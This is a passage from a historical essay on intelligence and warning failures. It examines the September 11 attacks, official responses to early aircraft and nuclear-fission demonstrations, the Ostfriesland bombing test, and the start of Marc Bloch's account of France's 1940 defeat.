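A telltale indicator is an observable sign, chosen in advance, that a particular danger is developing. The Commission believes that a red team, a group assigned to think as the enemy would, could have found a good one. Such a team would soon have noticed that al Qaeda had plenty of men willing to die but had never used one who could fly a large jet, so al Qaeda would have to recruit or train a pilot. An obvious indicator would have been a suspected terrorist taking lessons on large jets or trying to buy an advanced flight simulator.

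Two such signs appeared in the summer of 2001. In July an FBI agent in Phoenix wrote a memo about possible terrorists training at flight schools. On 16 August federal agents in Minnesota arrested Zacarias Moussaoui, a flight student, for breaking immigration rules. He had aroused suspicion by asking for fast-track training on large airliners. Tenet and other senior CIA officials received a briefing on the arrest headed "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly".

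The briefing had no effect on warning because of the missing steps. Learning to fly is legal and common, and it is evidence of an attack only to someone who already has in mind an attack that needs a pilot. The CIA's leaders were not considering such an attack, so they saw the arrest as an odd fact about a man whose right to be in the country had expired, and it did not make any particular threat seem more likely.

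Some people in the FBI did have the attack in mind. Jensen's *An Analysis of Failure* reproduces a conversation from the Commission's report between a supervisor in Minneapolis and an agent at FBI headquarters. The agent complained that the Minneapolis office had worded its request for a national security search warrant to get people "spun up". The supervisor said that he intended to do exactly that, because he was trying to stop someone from crashing a plane into the World Trade Center. The agent answered that this was not going to happen, and that they did not know whether Moussaoui was a terrorist.

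That answer contains two objections. "This is not going to happen" dismisses a possibility, apparently without analysis, and is as clear a failure of imagination as any in the case. The doubt about whether Moussaoui was a terrorist came from a lack of facts, which a search of his belongings might have supplied.

The agencies knew how to use the four steps, and had applied them to al Qaeda's efforts to obtain chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The Commission concludes that for other kinds of attack, the methods "did not fail; instead, they were not really tried".

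The Commission is probably too confident that trying these methods would have worked. A red team in 1999 would have produced many scenarios, each with its own indicators. Clarke testified that a warning about suicide hijackings would have been one more speculative theory among tens of thousands of threat reports, perhaps hundreds of thousands. Analysts using the method are supposed to handle this volume by concentrating on the most dangerous possibilities, but nobody can know where they would have ranked suicide hijackings, which the FAA's analysts had ranked last.

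### Zegart's organisational explanation

In *Spying Blind*, the political scientist Amy Zegart (2007) argues that the CIA and FBI failed because they could not adapt to the end of the Cold War, not because they lacked foresight. She counts 23 missed opportunities to disrupt the September 11 plot, 11 at the CIA and 12 at the FBI. She attributes them to agency cultures that resisted new ideas and tasks, promotion systems that rewarded the wrong work, and a structure in which nobody could match money to priorities.

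Her leading example is Khalid al-Mihdhar, who later helped hijack the plane that hit the Pentagon. In January 2000 the CIA watched him attend an al Qaeda meeting in Malaysia. It photographed him and learned his full name and passport number, and that he had a multiple-entry US visa. The CIA did not put him on the State Department's watch list until 23 August 2001, long after he had arrived in the United States, obtained a California identity card in his real name and started flying lessons.

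According to Zegart, the simplest reason for the delay is that the CIA had never been in the habit of putting al Qaeda suspects on the list, and its officers had no formal training or regular procedure for doing so. One employee told congressional investigators that he did not think even the CIA's special bin Laden unit was responsible for it. The unit's staff worked on al Qaeda every day and hardly needed persuading that it was dangerous. A rule requiring them to list suspects would have helped more than a richer picture of what the suspects might do.

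The FBI declared terrorism its top priority in 1998, but in 2001 only 6 per cent of its staff worked on counterterrorism, and new agents got more time for holidays than for counterterrorism training. Weeks before the September 11 attacks, an internal review gave failing grades to all 56 of its field offices. According to the Hoover Institution's *American Spies Are Fighting the Last War, Again*, the review was so embarrassing that the FBI classified it at a high level and made only a handful of copies.

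Reformers had been complaining about such problems for years. Zegart found 340 recommendations for improving the intelligence agencies in a dozen unclassified studies published between 1991 and 2001. The government carried out 35 of them before the September 11 attacks and took no action on 268, or 79 per cent. The count gives minor and major proposals equal weight, and some of the 340 may have been bad ideas. Still, with so many recommendations on record, it is hard to believe that nobody could imagine what was wrong.

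The Commission's list of ten missed operational opportunities supports her. Seven of them concern only Mihdhar, his companion Nawaf al-Hazmi or the meeting in Malaysia. To take any of those seven, an officer only had to tell another agency about a suspected terrorist with an American visa, without having to think of aircraft as weapons. In March 2000, for example, the CIA did not notice an incoming cable reporting that Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles, and the Commission found no evidence that anyone told the FBI.

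Missed opportunities do not prove that the attack could have been prevented. The Commission doubts that putting Mihdhar and Hazmi on the watch list would have been enough by itself. Neither man was a pilot, and al Qaeda had already coped when other recruits failed to enter the country. Readers of Zegart's *Amy Zegart Guest-Blogging This Week* (2007) raised the question of hindsight bias, since an opportunity is much easier to recognise once you know which suspects mattered.

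### Why warnings so often fail

Other critics doubt that any reform would have made much difference. Richard Posner, a federal judge, reviewed the Commission's report for the New York Times in 2004 under the title "The 9/11 Report: A Dissent". In a later book, he calls the Commission's analysis superficial and says it exaggerated the benefits of centralising intelligence and neglected the existing scholarship on surprise attacks. According to *Reading Richard Posner's Preventing Surprise Attacks* (Anderson, 2005), he concludes that governments had probably already reached the limits of what they can do to prevent such attacks, and that reforms may solve some problems while making others worse.

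Posner and Zegart disagree about organisation. The CIA's *Review Uncertain Shield*, a review of one of Posner's later books, quotes his view that "most intelligence failures are not failures of organization", and the reviewer strongly agrees. Judging by Mihdhar's case, Zegart is right about why the agencies lost track of the suspects, but Posner may still be right that finding them would not have stopped the attack.

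Richard Falkenrath, a former deputy homeland security adviser in the Bush White House, admired the 9/11 Commission's history of the plot. But in his review, *The 9/11 Commission Report*, Falkenrath (2004) objects that the Commission's discussion of the four failures does not explain how different policies could have prevented the attacks or say which officials were responsible. He was not a neutral reader, given his former position, but his objection is fair. The Commission shows that leaders underestimated al Qaeda, but admits it cannot know whether any particular step would have defeated the plot.

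Some of the scholarship Posner had in mind was decades old. Betts (1978) argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* that better organisation cannot prevent intelligence failures, because the evidence is ambiguous, judgement is ambivalent and reforms decay. The Commission found an example of such decay. A 1992 study for the director of central intelligence recommended strengthening the office responsible for warning, but the proposals languished under his successors.

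Betts attributes most major failures to the thinking of leaders, who often hear a correct estimate and dismiss it. One of his examples is David Elazar, the Israeli chief of staff. In May 1973 the Israeli command thought an Arab attack fairly likely, and Elazar took the threat more seriously than his intelligence officers did. No attack came. When the signs returned in October, Elazar could imagine a war, but after the false alarm he lacked the credibility to argue with his intelligence officers, and this time the attack came.

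In *Surprise Attack*, Betts (1982) extends the argument to the German invasion of the Soviet Union in 1941, the Korean War and several other cases. Stalin had abundant warning of the German attack, but he believed he could prevent it by avoiding defensive measures that might provoke Hitler. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* cites similar findings by Borer, Twining and Burkett on the Tet Offensive in Vietnam and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Intelligence agencies gave clear warnings, but leaders whose policies conflicted with those warnings gave them little recognition.

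In *Intelligence and Surprise Attack*, Erik Dahl (2013), a retired naval intelligence officer, compares intelligence successes and failures, including Pearl Harbor, the Battle of Midway, the embassy bombings in East Africa and the attacks of 2001. He concludes that the key to stopping an attack is precise, tactical intelligence about a particular plot, together with leaders who are willing to listen and act, rather than more imagination or better analysis. Broad strategic warnings that an enemy is dangerous and will probably strike rarely prevent an attack.

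Pearl Harbor and Midway are useful to compare because the same two sides fought both battles, only six months apart. Before Midway, American codebreakers worked out where the Japanese fleet would attack and roughly when. Admiral Chester Nimitz believed them and had his carriers waiting.

The warnings in 2001 were broad. In the spring and summer, agencies received reports that al Qaeda planned "something very, very, very big", and Tenet later told the 9/11 Commission that "the system was blinking red". The more specific reports pointed overseas, so the government took most of its precautions there. A briefing for President Bush on 6 August was titled "Bin Ladin Determined to Strike in US", but taking it entirely seriously would not have told him what to guard.

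Dahl's method has an advantage over an official inquiry into one disaster, which can nearly always find people who lacked imagination but does not examine whether the officials who stopped other plots had any more of it. In December 1999 an alert customs agent at the Canadian border caught Ahmed Ressam with explosives for an attack on Los Angeles airport, and she needed no theory about al Qaeda's strategy to do so. Testimony to Congress that Brookings published as *The 9/11 Commission Report* makes a similar point, that good intelligence work also depends on common sense and "walking the beat".

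Imagination still matters under Dahl's two conditions. Moussaoui's arrest was tactical intelligence about a particular man, but it lacked a receptive reader. Leaders are more receptive to a report when they already think the danger is possible, which is close to what the Commission means by imagination. Ressam's arrest made the whole government more receptive. Together with the arrests of al Qaeda members in Jordan and the general anxiety about computer failures at the millennium, it led the FBI to share information freely and local police to watch for terrorists for a few weeks, before everyone relaxed.

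### Predictable surprises and normalised deviance

Two ideas from the study of organisations overlap with imagination failure, and writers sometimes use all three for the same disaster.

In *Predictable Surprises* (2004), the management scholars Max Bazerman and Michael Watkins define a predictable surprise as an event that catches people off guard even though they had all the information needed to anticipate it. Typically, leaders know that a problem exists and is getting worse. Fixing it would require a definite sacrifice now, while the benefit is avoiding a disaster, for which nobody gets credit.

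Passenger screening at American airports fits this description. Gore's commission drew attention to lax screening in 1996. On 11 September a computer system selected several of the hijackers for extra scrutiny, but staff applied it only to their checked luggage, and all 19 men got through. Officials could have seen the weakness without imagining a suicide attack, because it would also have let an ordinary hijacker through. The test is therefore whether the people responsible had already accepted that the problem existed. If they had, describing the danger more vividly might have added urgency but would not have told them anything new.

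The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea of the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke apart after lift-off on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets. Hot gas had damaged some of these rings on earlier flights, although the design did not allow for any such damage. Engineers and managers examined the damage, decided that the risk was acceptable and flew again. With each safe return the damage seemed more normal to them, until they came to expect what would once have alarmed them.

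The shuttle engineers had seen and measured the danger, but they made the mistake of repeatedly relaxing the limit on what they would accept. To distinguish this from a failure of imagination, an investigator can look for a series of earlier warning signs that people recorded, discussed and tolerated. American policy towards al Qaeda was somewhat similar, since neither Bill Clinton nor George W. Bush responded with force to the bombing of the destroyer *Cole*, which killed 17 sailors in October 2000. But the comparison is loose, because the government had no agreed limit on terrorist attacks that it gradually relaxed, and it never assessed the risk of a suicide hijacking and then chose to accept it.

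### The parts that imagination explains

A failure of imagination explains very little about the case of Mihdhar and Hazmi. The officers who tracked them already suspected a terrorist operation, but they stopped sharing information because nobody was clearly responsible for passing it on. The FBI lacked the facts, while the CIA had them and failed to act. The lack of a procedure for shooting down a hijacked plane was also a failure to act, because Clarke had already demonstrated the problem to the agencies concerned.

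Failure of imagination is a stronger explanation for why officials misjudged the scale of the attacks. They had good evidence that al Qaeda wanted to kill large numbers of people, yet many still saw the group as a worse version of a familiar nuisance. This probably weakened the response but may not have changed the outcome. Clarke, who took the threat as seriously as anyone, admitted that his policy advice would not have prevented the attacks even if the new administration had accepted it immediately.

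The warning system is a mixed case. Several agencies had thought of a suicide hijacking, but the Counterterrorist Center, which was responsible for warning of terrorist attacks, never analysed the possibility. It applied its full method only to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. One likely reason is that its analysts associated only those weapons with mass killing. If so, they underestimated the danger from aircraft because crashing one was an unfamiliar way to kill thousands.

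Imagination mattered most inside the planes hijacked on September 11. The FAA had trained crews not to confront hijackers, which made sense as long as hijackers wanted to land and bargain. The cockpit doors were weak, and nobody had told the crews that a hijacker might want to fly the plane himself. Changing the training would have taken very little. The passengers on the fourth plane had no new equipment or training, but they had learned that America was under attack, and they forced the plane down before it could reach Washington.

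## Why early demonstrations mislead

Officials have often come away from an early demonstration, the first public or official showing of a technology, less concerned than they should have been. They were better placed than the CIA's analysts in 2001, who never examined how terrorists might use an aircraft, because they had seen the technology work and did not need anyone to suggest it to them. But what they saw was a poor guide to what would follow.

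### What a first showing leaves out

People tend to judge a new device by what it can do at a demonstration and to ignore how fast it is improving. Suppose a device has 1 per cent of the performance it would need to matter in war, and its performance doubles every year. It reaches 8 per cent after three years and 64 per cent after six, and passes the threshold in under seven. It is below 10 per cent for the first half of that time, so it looks hopeless.

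A second look does not help much if the observer extrapolates in a straight line. After three years he has seen a gain of 7 percentage points, so he expects the remaining 92 to take almost 40 years, when at the doubling rate they take less than four.

The distance an aeroplane could fly grew very quickly at first. On 17 December 1903 Wilbur and Orville Wright, bicycle makers from Dayton, Ohio, made the first powered flights, the longest of which covered 852 feet. On 5 October 1905 Wilbur flew about 24 miles, which was 150 times as far and amounts to a doubling every three months. That rate did not last. Wilbur's best flight of 1908 was only about three times as long as the one in 1905, so an observer who extrapolated from the early rate would have been as wrong as one who ignored it.

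People also judge a device by the jobs they already need done. Armies used cavalry to find the enemy, so they asked whether an aeroplane could scout better than a horseman. The inventors did not foresee much more. In a 1917 letter reproduced in *Air Power*, a collection of aviation quotations, Orville Wright wrote that he and his brother had expected their invention to make further wars practically impossible.

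Early demonstrations also mislead when a device still lacks other inventions it needs to be much use. An aeroplane of 1910 had no practical radio, so its pilot had to land or drop a note to report what he had seen. It had no bombsight and no machine gun that could fire safely through the propeller. The Italian pilot who dropped the first bombs from an aeroplane, over Libya in November 1911, threw them out by hand. These gaps were fair objections to the aeroplanes of the day, but engineers filled most of them within five years.

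Demonstrations usually take place in harmless settings because the organisers want to impress the audience without hurting anyone. Most people first saw aeroplanes at races and air shows, where the pilots were sportsmen competing for prizes. Someone who means harm will think of other uses. According to *Air Power*, the French racing pilot Jules Védrines said some time before 1914 that nothing could stop him from crashing onto a battleship with 400 kilograms of explosives in the cockpit. The collection gives no source, so he may never have said it, but the attack would have required only an existing aeroplane and a pilot prepared to die.

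Finally, a demonstration involves only one or a few machines, so it cannot show what large numbers of them can do. The two sides had a few hundred aeroplanes between them when the First World War began, and French factories alone built some 50,000 before it ended. With one aeroplane an army could get a report on the battlefield, but with thousands it could also prevent the other side from getting any.

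### The Wright brothers' offers

In January 1905 the Wrights wrote to their congressman to offer the US government a flying machine for scouting and carrying messages. They had made more than a hundred flights the previous year, the longest lasting about five minutes. The letter reached the Army's Board of Ordnance and Fortification, which replied that it could not pay for experiments and would consider a flying machine only after its inventors had brought it to "the stage of practical operation".

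The Wrights had not asked for money to experiment. They wrote again in October, after the 24-mile flight, and offered to supply a machine that the Army would pay for only if it passed its trials. The Board declined to set any requirements until somebody produced a machine that could fly level and carry an operator, which the Wrights had already done and had just reported to the government.

The Board had reason to be wary. In 1898 it had given $50,000 to Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, to build a flying machine. Langley's machine fell into the Potomac twice in the autumn of 1903, the second time nine days before the Wrights flew, and congressmen and newspapers mocked the Army for funding it. The Board also received many letters from would-be inventors, and its members seem to have treated the Wrights' letters like the rest, without reading them closely enough to see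 that they were different.

The Wrights' secrecy made the mistake easier. They feared that rivals would copy their machine, so they refused to show it to buyers who had not signed a contract, and they did not fly at all between October 1905 and May 1908. Buyers had to trust two unknown men about something most experts doubted. But the Board sent nobody to Dayton, where several local people had watched the flights and could have described them.

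British officials took the brothers more seriously at first. Lieutenant-Colonel John Capper, who ran the Army's balloon work, visited them in the autumn of 1904. He did not see the machine fly, but he believed them and encouraged them to make an offer. In 1905 they asked for £500 for every mile of the machine's best trial flight, which after October would have come to about £12,000. The War Office wanted an officer to see a flight before it agreed to anything, but the brothers wanted an agreement first. Talks continued on and off, but the War Office would not pay their price, partly because Capper thought his own men could build an aeroplane for less.

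His men were slower than he hoped. The Army's first aeroplane did not fly until October 1908, when it covered less than 1,400 feet and crashed. In 1909 a government committee advised that aeroplanes had not yet proved useful in war, and the War Office, which had spent about £2,500 on the work, stopped it to save money. That July the French engineer Louis Blériot flew across the Channel. A few days later an American magazine, quoted in *Air Power*, commented that the British now realised the aeroplane was "not a toy, but a possible instrument of warfare".

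The US Army changed its mind sooner than the British. In December 1907 its Signal Corps invited bids for a flying machine that could carry two people at 40 miles an hour and stay in the air for an hour. The Wrights won the contract, flew for the Army in 1908 and delivered a machine in 1909. Congress did not give the Army a substantial sum for more aeroplanes until 1911.

In 1905 the American Board lacked facts mainly because it had already decided what sort of letter it was reading and so did not look for them. That is closer to a failure of imagination than to bad luck. The British case is different, because Capper had considered the possibility and had good reason to believe in it. His superiors haggled over the price in 1905 and 1906, which was reasonable. In 1909 they judged the aeroplane by what it could do that year, and the decision to save £2,500 was a failure to act.

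### Foch's remark and the French army

Ferdinand Foch, who commanded the Allied armies on the Western Front in 1918, is supposed to have dismissed the aeroplane a few years earlier. In the usual English version, he says that aviation is "fine as a sport" but worthless as an instrument of war. The collection *Air Power* dates the remark to 1911 without giving a source, and describes Foch as professor of strategy at the École supérieure de guerre, the French staff college.

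The French version is older. Robert de Beauplan, a journalist on the newspaper *Le Matin*, attended the Circuit de l'Est, an air race that the paper organised in August 1910. On the plateau of Malzéville, near Nancy, Foch supposedly took his arm as the party walked back to the cars and told him that it was all sport, but "for the Army, the aeroplane is zero". Jean de Pierrefeu, who had the story from Beauplan, published it in *Plutarque a menti* (1923). The historian Marc Bloch copied the remark from there into a note that he wrote in July 1942 for *L'étrange défaite* (1946), his account of the fall of France.

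The earliest source traced is therefore a book that Pierrefeu, who was not there, published 13 years after the event. He wrote it to deflate the reputations of the French generals, so the story suited him. He also wrongly describes Foch as the commander of X Corps in 1910. Foch was head of the staff college from 1908 to 1911 and did not command an army corps until later. The English version places him at the right institution but gives him a post he had held about ten years before. These mistakes do not prove that Beauplan invented the conversation, since a journalist might well remember a general's joke more accurately than his post. But the sources are too weak to establish Foch's exact words.

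If he did say it, he had some reason to. The race he had been watching attracted 35 entrants, but only ten started and two completed the course under the rules. The winner averaged 67 kilometres an hour over 805 kilometres, in stages spread over more than a week. Robène (2013) writes in *Les sports aériens* that the French still widely regarded aviation as a sport on the eve of the First World War, although the army had been watching it with cautious interest.

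Foch apparently changed his mind. *Air Power* quotes him as saying that soldiers always imagine the next war will resemble the last, and that the potential of large-scale air attack was "almost incalculable". This quotation has no date or source either. If it is genuine, it probably dates from the 1920s, since *Air Power* calls him a Marshal of France, a rank he received in August 1918, and he died in 1929. Recognizing the potential of air attack required little foresight by then, since, as Bloch remarks, even the strategists had had time between 1914 and 1918 to understand.

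Foch's opinion of aeroplanes in 1910 matters less than writers often assume, because as head of the staff college he did not buy them. According to Villatoux (1997), in *Joffre*, General Roques, the director of engineers at the War Ministry, had already ordered five in September 1909, mainly for observation. A month after the race at which Foch is supposed to have spoken, the army used aeroplanes in its large autumn manoeuvres in Picardy. The pilots scouted at short and long range and carried dispatches well enough that in October the government created a permanent inspectorate of military aviation under Roques.

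*Le Grand Concours d'Aviation Militaire de Reims 1911*, an account of the 1911 military aeroplane competition, describes how army leaders concluded from Picardy that the aeroplanes of 1910 could observe for the artillery but were now largely sporting machines, unsuited to other military work. Foch is supposed to have said almost the same thing, but the army leaders concluded that they needed better aeroplanes, and held the competition to get manufacturers to build them. Entrants had to fly 300 kilometres without landing while carrying a load of 300 kilograms.

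Roques also refused to settle in advance what aeroplanes were for. Villatoux quotes an official note of 1910 which argues that science and industry were moving so fast that any fixed organisation would soon break, and that the army should keep adapting it instead. This was sensible for a machine whose rate of improvement mattered more than its present performance. By 1911 a French advocate of military aviation, quoted in asoublies1418.fr's *Manœuvres du 7° Corps (Automne 1911)*, was calling aeroplanes as indispensable to armies as guns or rifles and warning that delay would not make them cheaper. In *The Aeroplane in War*, Claude Grahame-White and Harper called the aeroplane "still a crude machine", but thought that manoeuvres in France and Germany and the war in Tripoli had proved its military value.

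Joseph Joffre became chief of the general staff in July 1911. An officer who served with him in his last years noted his "absence of curiosity and imagination". Yet Joffre listened to enthusiasts and made decisions. In the manoeuvres of 1912 the army used 48 aeroplanes in five squadrons. Joffre noticed that observers could see little from above 700 or 800 metres, so they would have to fly low, where infantry could shoot them. He therefore asked for armour. In April 1913 he signed a report that called for two types of aircraft, one for long-range reconnaissance that could also attack targets on the ground, and an armoured one, with a speed of at least 120 kilometres an hour, to attack other aircraft. He proposed to guarantee manufacturers a profitable sale if their prototypes met the conditions, with deliveries from July 1914.

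Villatoux concludes that the high command's hostility to aviation is a myth. She seems to be right about purchases and organisation, but some of her own evidence suggests that the army had not thought hard enough about how to use aircraft. Georges Bellenger, who led one of the squadrons in 1912, complained that the staffs talked learnedly about aircraft for fighting, bombing and directing artillery but did nothing to bring them about. He said they had only a "verbal conviction". The instruction Joffre signed in April 1914 still confined aeroplanes to locating the enemy.

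The war showed the military value of aeroplanes within about three months. In September 1914 airmen helped detect that the German armies were turning east of Paris, which made the French counterattack on the Marne possible. The same month, French guns directed from the air destroyed half the artillery of a German corps near Triaucourt. On 10 November Joffre signed a note that admitted aeroplanes were more than the reconnaissance tool people had once supposed, and divided the squadrons by task. An army with no aircraft, factories or pilots could not have changed so quickly. Before the war, the French army had imagined enough to buy aeroplanes and experiment with them every autumn. It had also conceived of air combat and bombing, but had done little to prepare for them.

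### The sinking of the Ostfriesland

In July 1921 American airmen sank the *Ostfriesland*, a battleship Germany had surrendered after the war, and the public drew a conclusion far too favourable to the aeroplane. Brigadier General William "Billy" Mitchell, the assistant chief of the Army's Air Service, was behind the demonstration. He wanted an independent air force and had told Congress that aircraft could sink any ship afloat.

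The *Ostfriesland* was anchored off the coast of Virginia without a crew. The Navy required the bombing to proceed in stages so that inspectors could board and examine the damage. On 20 July the aircraft dropped fairly small bombs, which let in some water but left the ship afloat. The next morning they hit it with bombs of about 1,000 pounds. Around noon Mitchell's crews dropped six 2,000-pound bombs, deliberately aiming at the water beside the ship because an underwater explosion pushes a great mass of water against the hull below the armour. The ship rolled over and sank in about twenty minutes.

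Mitchell thought he had proved his case, but many naval officers thought he had proved very little, because the ship could not steer out of the way or shoot back and had nobody aboard to pump out water and close off flooded compartments. *Air Power* quotes Theodore Roosevelt Jr., the assistant secretary of the Navy, as saying that he had once seen a man kill a lion with a light rifle, "but that doesn't mean that a 30-30 rifle is a lion gun".

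Roosevelt's comparison is good because a single success under chosen conditions shows that something can happen, but not how often it would happen under others. But airmen answered, with good reason, that the conditions hampered them too. The pauses for inspection and the light bombs of the first day had no equivalent in war. The Navy had also built its battleships on the assumption that the main danger was a shell striking the armour, so the sinking of a ship without a direct hit from the largest bombs was new information, whether or not a crew was aboard.

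*Air Power* also repeats insults that Secretary of War Newton Baker and Secretary of the Navy Josephus Daniels supposedly aimed at Mitchell's idea. Baker is said to have offered to stand on the bridge while Mitchell tried to hit the ship. The collection gives no source for either insult. Both men left office in March 1921, four months before the sinking, so if they said these things, they were predicting the result rather than refusing to accept it.

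The official reaction was more moderate. In August 1921 a joint board of the two services reported that aircraft with large enough bombs could sink any existing warship, but that the battleship was still "the backbone of the fleet". The Navy kept building up its own aviation, including its first aircraft carrier. In 1924 it set off large charges close to the hull of the unfinished battleship *Washington* to simulate near misses. The ship stayed afloat, and the Navy had to sink it with gunfire.

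Later events supported parts of both readings, showing that Mitchell was right about the danger to battleships but largely wrong about the method. On 10 December 1941, Japanese aircraft sank the British battleship *Prince of Wales* and the battlecruiser *Repulse* off Malaya, although both ships were moving and firing. The aircraft did most of the damage with torpedoes. High-altitude bombing, roughly the method Mitchell's admirers had in mind, usually missed moving warships.

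In 1921 both sides could clearly imagine the next naval war, and both had a budget to defend. But neither knew how often aircraft would hit a ship that was manoeuvring and defending itself, and they could not learn this from the test. More tests against moving, radio-controlled targets would have been the best way to find out.

### Rutherford's "moonshine"

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, told the British Association for the Advancement of Science that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine", according to the next day's *Times*.

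Rutherford was commenting on a demonstration from his own laboratory. In 1932 John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had fired protons at lithium and split some of its nuclei. Each split released about 17 million electronvolts (a unit of energy) from a proton carrying half a million or less. But only about one proton in a hundred million caused a split, so at half a million electronvolts per proton, the experimenters used roughly three million times as much energy as they got back. Rutherford correctly told his audience that this was a very inefficient way to produce energy.

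The doubling arithmetic would not have helped Rutherford. Better accelerators would have improved the yield, but protons lose most of their energy to the electrons around the nuclei, and extending any trend in this experiment would not have led to a power station. The route that worked began with the neutron, which James Chadwick had discovered in the same laboratory in 1932. The neutron has no electric charge, so nuclei do not repel it.

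The newspaper report irritated Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany for London. He later said that the answer came to him as he crossed a street in Bloomsbury. If a nucleus that absorbed one neutron released two, those two could split two more nuclei, and the number would keep doubling. After 80 doublings, one neutron would have become about a million billion billion, roughly the number of atoms in a pound of uranium. Such a chain reaction could produce power or an explosion.

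In 1934 Szilard applied for patents describing a chain reaction. He saw that it would need a minimum amount of material, because too many neutrons would escape from a smaller lump. He did not know which element would sustain the reaction. He suspected beryllium, which does not work, and tried others without success. The War Office saw no reason to keep the patent secret, so in 1936 he assigned it to the Admiralty, which kept it secret. In December 1938 he wrote to the Admiralty that he had given up hope and that the patent could lapse.

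That same week in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann finished the experiments that proved Szilard wrong to give up. They had bombarded uranium with neutrons and found barium, an element just over half as heavy. Hahn's former colleague Lise Meitner, by then a refugee in Sweden, and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus had split in two, which Frisch called fission. By the spring of 1939 several groups, including Szilard's, had found that fission released more than one extra neutron on average. Szilard had already asked the Admiralty to ignore his letter.

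Like Comte, Rutherford in 1933 lacked a fact that nobody had yet discovered, so his error was not a failure of imagination. Still, he would have been wiser to criticise only the experiment, and not the people who hoped for better ones. He may have been more open in private. John Jenkin, a historian of science, has argued that Rutherford advised Maurice Hankey, the Cabinet secretary, that the government should keep an eye on the subject.

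Physicists' failure to recognize nuclear fission between 1934 and 1938 is harder to excuse. In 1934, Enrico Fermi's group in Rome bombarded uranium with neutrons and must have split it many times, but they believed they had made new elements heavier than uranium. The German chemist Ida Noddack objected in print that the nucleus might have broken into several large pieces. Physicists had the means to run the chemical test she suggested, but hardly any of them ran it or took her seriously, because they had never seen a nucleus lose more than a small fragment.

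Something similar happened again after fission was discovered. Natural uranium is more than 99 per cent uranium-238, but Niels Bohr explained early in 1939 that the rare form, uranium-235, accounts for most of the fission by slow neutrons. Most physicists who considered a bomb assumed it would use natural uranium and concluded that it would weigh many tons or would not explode at all. Frisch had just written a review article taking that view when he began to wonder what would happen with a lump of pure uranium-235. He and Rudolf Peierls, another refugee from Germany, did the calculation in Birmingham.

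In a memorandum of March 1940, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls estimated that a bomb would need at least about 600 grams of uranium-235, and that a five-kilogram bomb would be as powerful as several thousand tons of dynamite. They thought that an industrial plant could separate enough uranium-235, that no shelter would protect people from such a bomb, and that Germany might already be building one. The 600-gram estimate was far too low, since a bare sphere of uranium-235 needs about 50 kilograms to sustain a chain reaction. The error may have helped, because a bomb that needed 50 kilograms of a material nobody had yet separated in any visible quantity would have been much easier to put off.

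The British government acted quickly. A committee of scientists, later called the MAUD Committee, first met in April 1940 and reported in July 1941 that a bomb was feasible. It sent its papers to Washington, where Lyman Briggs, the chairman of the American uranium committee, locked them in his safe without showing them to his members. Mark Oliphant, a visiting Australian physicist, discovered this in August and travelled around the country telling people about the findings himself. British scientists had therefore lacked the right question until March 1940, since Bohr had published the necessary physics a year before, whereas the members of the American committee lacked information that their chairman already had.

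### Most unimpressive demonstrations lead nowhere

In all these cases, the technology eventually mattered. For every machine like the Wrights', officials saw many that did not work or never improved, and hardly anyone writes about the people who correctly ignored those failures. The French army had paid for Clément Ader's steam-powered aeroplane, which failed its trial in 1897, just as the American Board had paid for Langley's.

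Buyers sometimes cannot tell a worthless invention from a breakthrough. In 1924 the British inventor Harry Grindell Matthews claimed to have a ray that could stop engines at a distance. He gave Air Ministry officials a small demonstration in his laboratory, but he would not explain how the ray worked or let them test it under their own conditions. They offered him £1,000 if he could stop an engine that they supplied. He refused, and nobody ever saw the ray do what he claimed. The Wrights had also asked buyers to commit before they could examine the invention properly. A rule against such offers would have correctly excluded Matthews but also excluded the Wrights, and in most years an official would have met more people like Matthews.

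Suppose that one unimpressive demonstration in 50 leads to something important. Preparing fully for any of them costs £1 million, and being unprepared for the one that matters costs £30 million. Preparing for all 50 would cost £50 million to prevent a £30 million loss, so ignoring them all is the better of the two choices. But an official could also send somebody to look again every year. At £10,000 a visit, visiting all 50 inventors every year for ten years would cost £5 million. Preparing for the one that keeps improving would bring the total to £6 million.

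The sums are invented, and the visits are worthwhile only if the improvement is gradual enough to notice in time. They would have worked for the aeroplane but not for nuclear energy before 1938, when there was only an inefficient experiment to see. After that, a yearly conversation with a physicist would have been enough. The French manoeuvres served much the same purpose as the visits, because the staff could compare each autumn's aeroplanes with the previous year's. By contrast, the American Board told the Wrights that it would be pleased to hear from them again when their machine was perfected.

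## The fall of France in 1940

Before 1914 the French army tested new aeroplanes every autumn, and by 1940 it had thousands of tanks. Germany attacked in the west on 10 May 1940, and the French government signed an armistice six weeks later, on 22 June. Few people had expected this. In the summer of 1939 Time's *FRANCE*, a profile of the French commander-in-chief, Maurice Gamelin, had called his army "the world's finest military machine". *The Fall of France* (Correll, 2018) quotes an almost as admiring assessment by the military editor of the New York Times.

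The historian Marc Bloch, who served in the campaign as a reserve officer, thought France lost because its commanders could not conceive of the war they were fighting. His account has shaped most later explanations, although historians have challenged nearly every part of it.

### Bloch's argument

Bloch was a medievalist who had fought in the First World War. In 1940 he ran fuel supplies for the First Army, which he called the most motorised on the French front. The job gave him a close view of one army's headquarters but not of the decisions above it. Bloch writes that on the morning of 10 May he arrived at the general staff's fuel service in Meaux to collect petrol coupons and could not understand why the officers there seemed embarrassed. Nobody had told him that the invasion had begun during the night.

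He wrote *L'étrange défaite* (*Strange Defeat*) between July and September of that year. The core of its military argument has four steps:

1. War had changed since 1918, above all in its tempo.
2. French commanders had evidence of the change, including the German campaign in Poland in September 1939.
3. They still could not adjust their thinking to it.
4. This inability caused the defeat.

The essay *Strange defeat*, which shares its title with Marc Bloch's book, quotes the book's English translation at length. Bloch says French leaders were "incapable of thinking in terms of a new war" and calls the German victory "a triumph of intellect". He complains that "the metronome at headquarters was always set at too slow a beat", and adds that the fighting troops were no better than the staff at adjusting to German speed.

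Bloch had seen the effects himself. Almost every day in mid-May he learned that the Germans had captured another fuel depot behind his army. His headquarters moved from Valenciennes to Douai on 18 May and on to Lens the next day. He thought the French could have done better with the weapons they had. They could have placed small, mobile groups with machine guns and anti-tank guns along the main roads, which the Germans needed for their advance, instead of trying to hold a continuous line hundreds of kilometres long.

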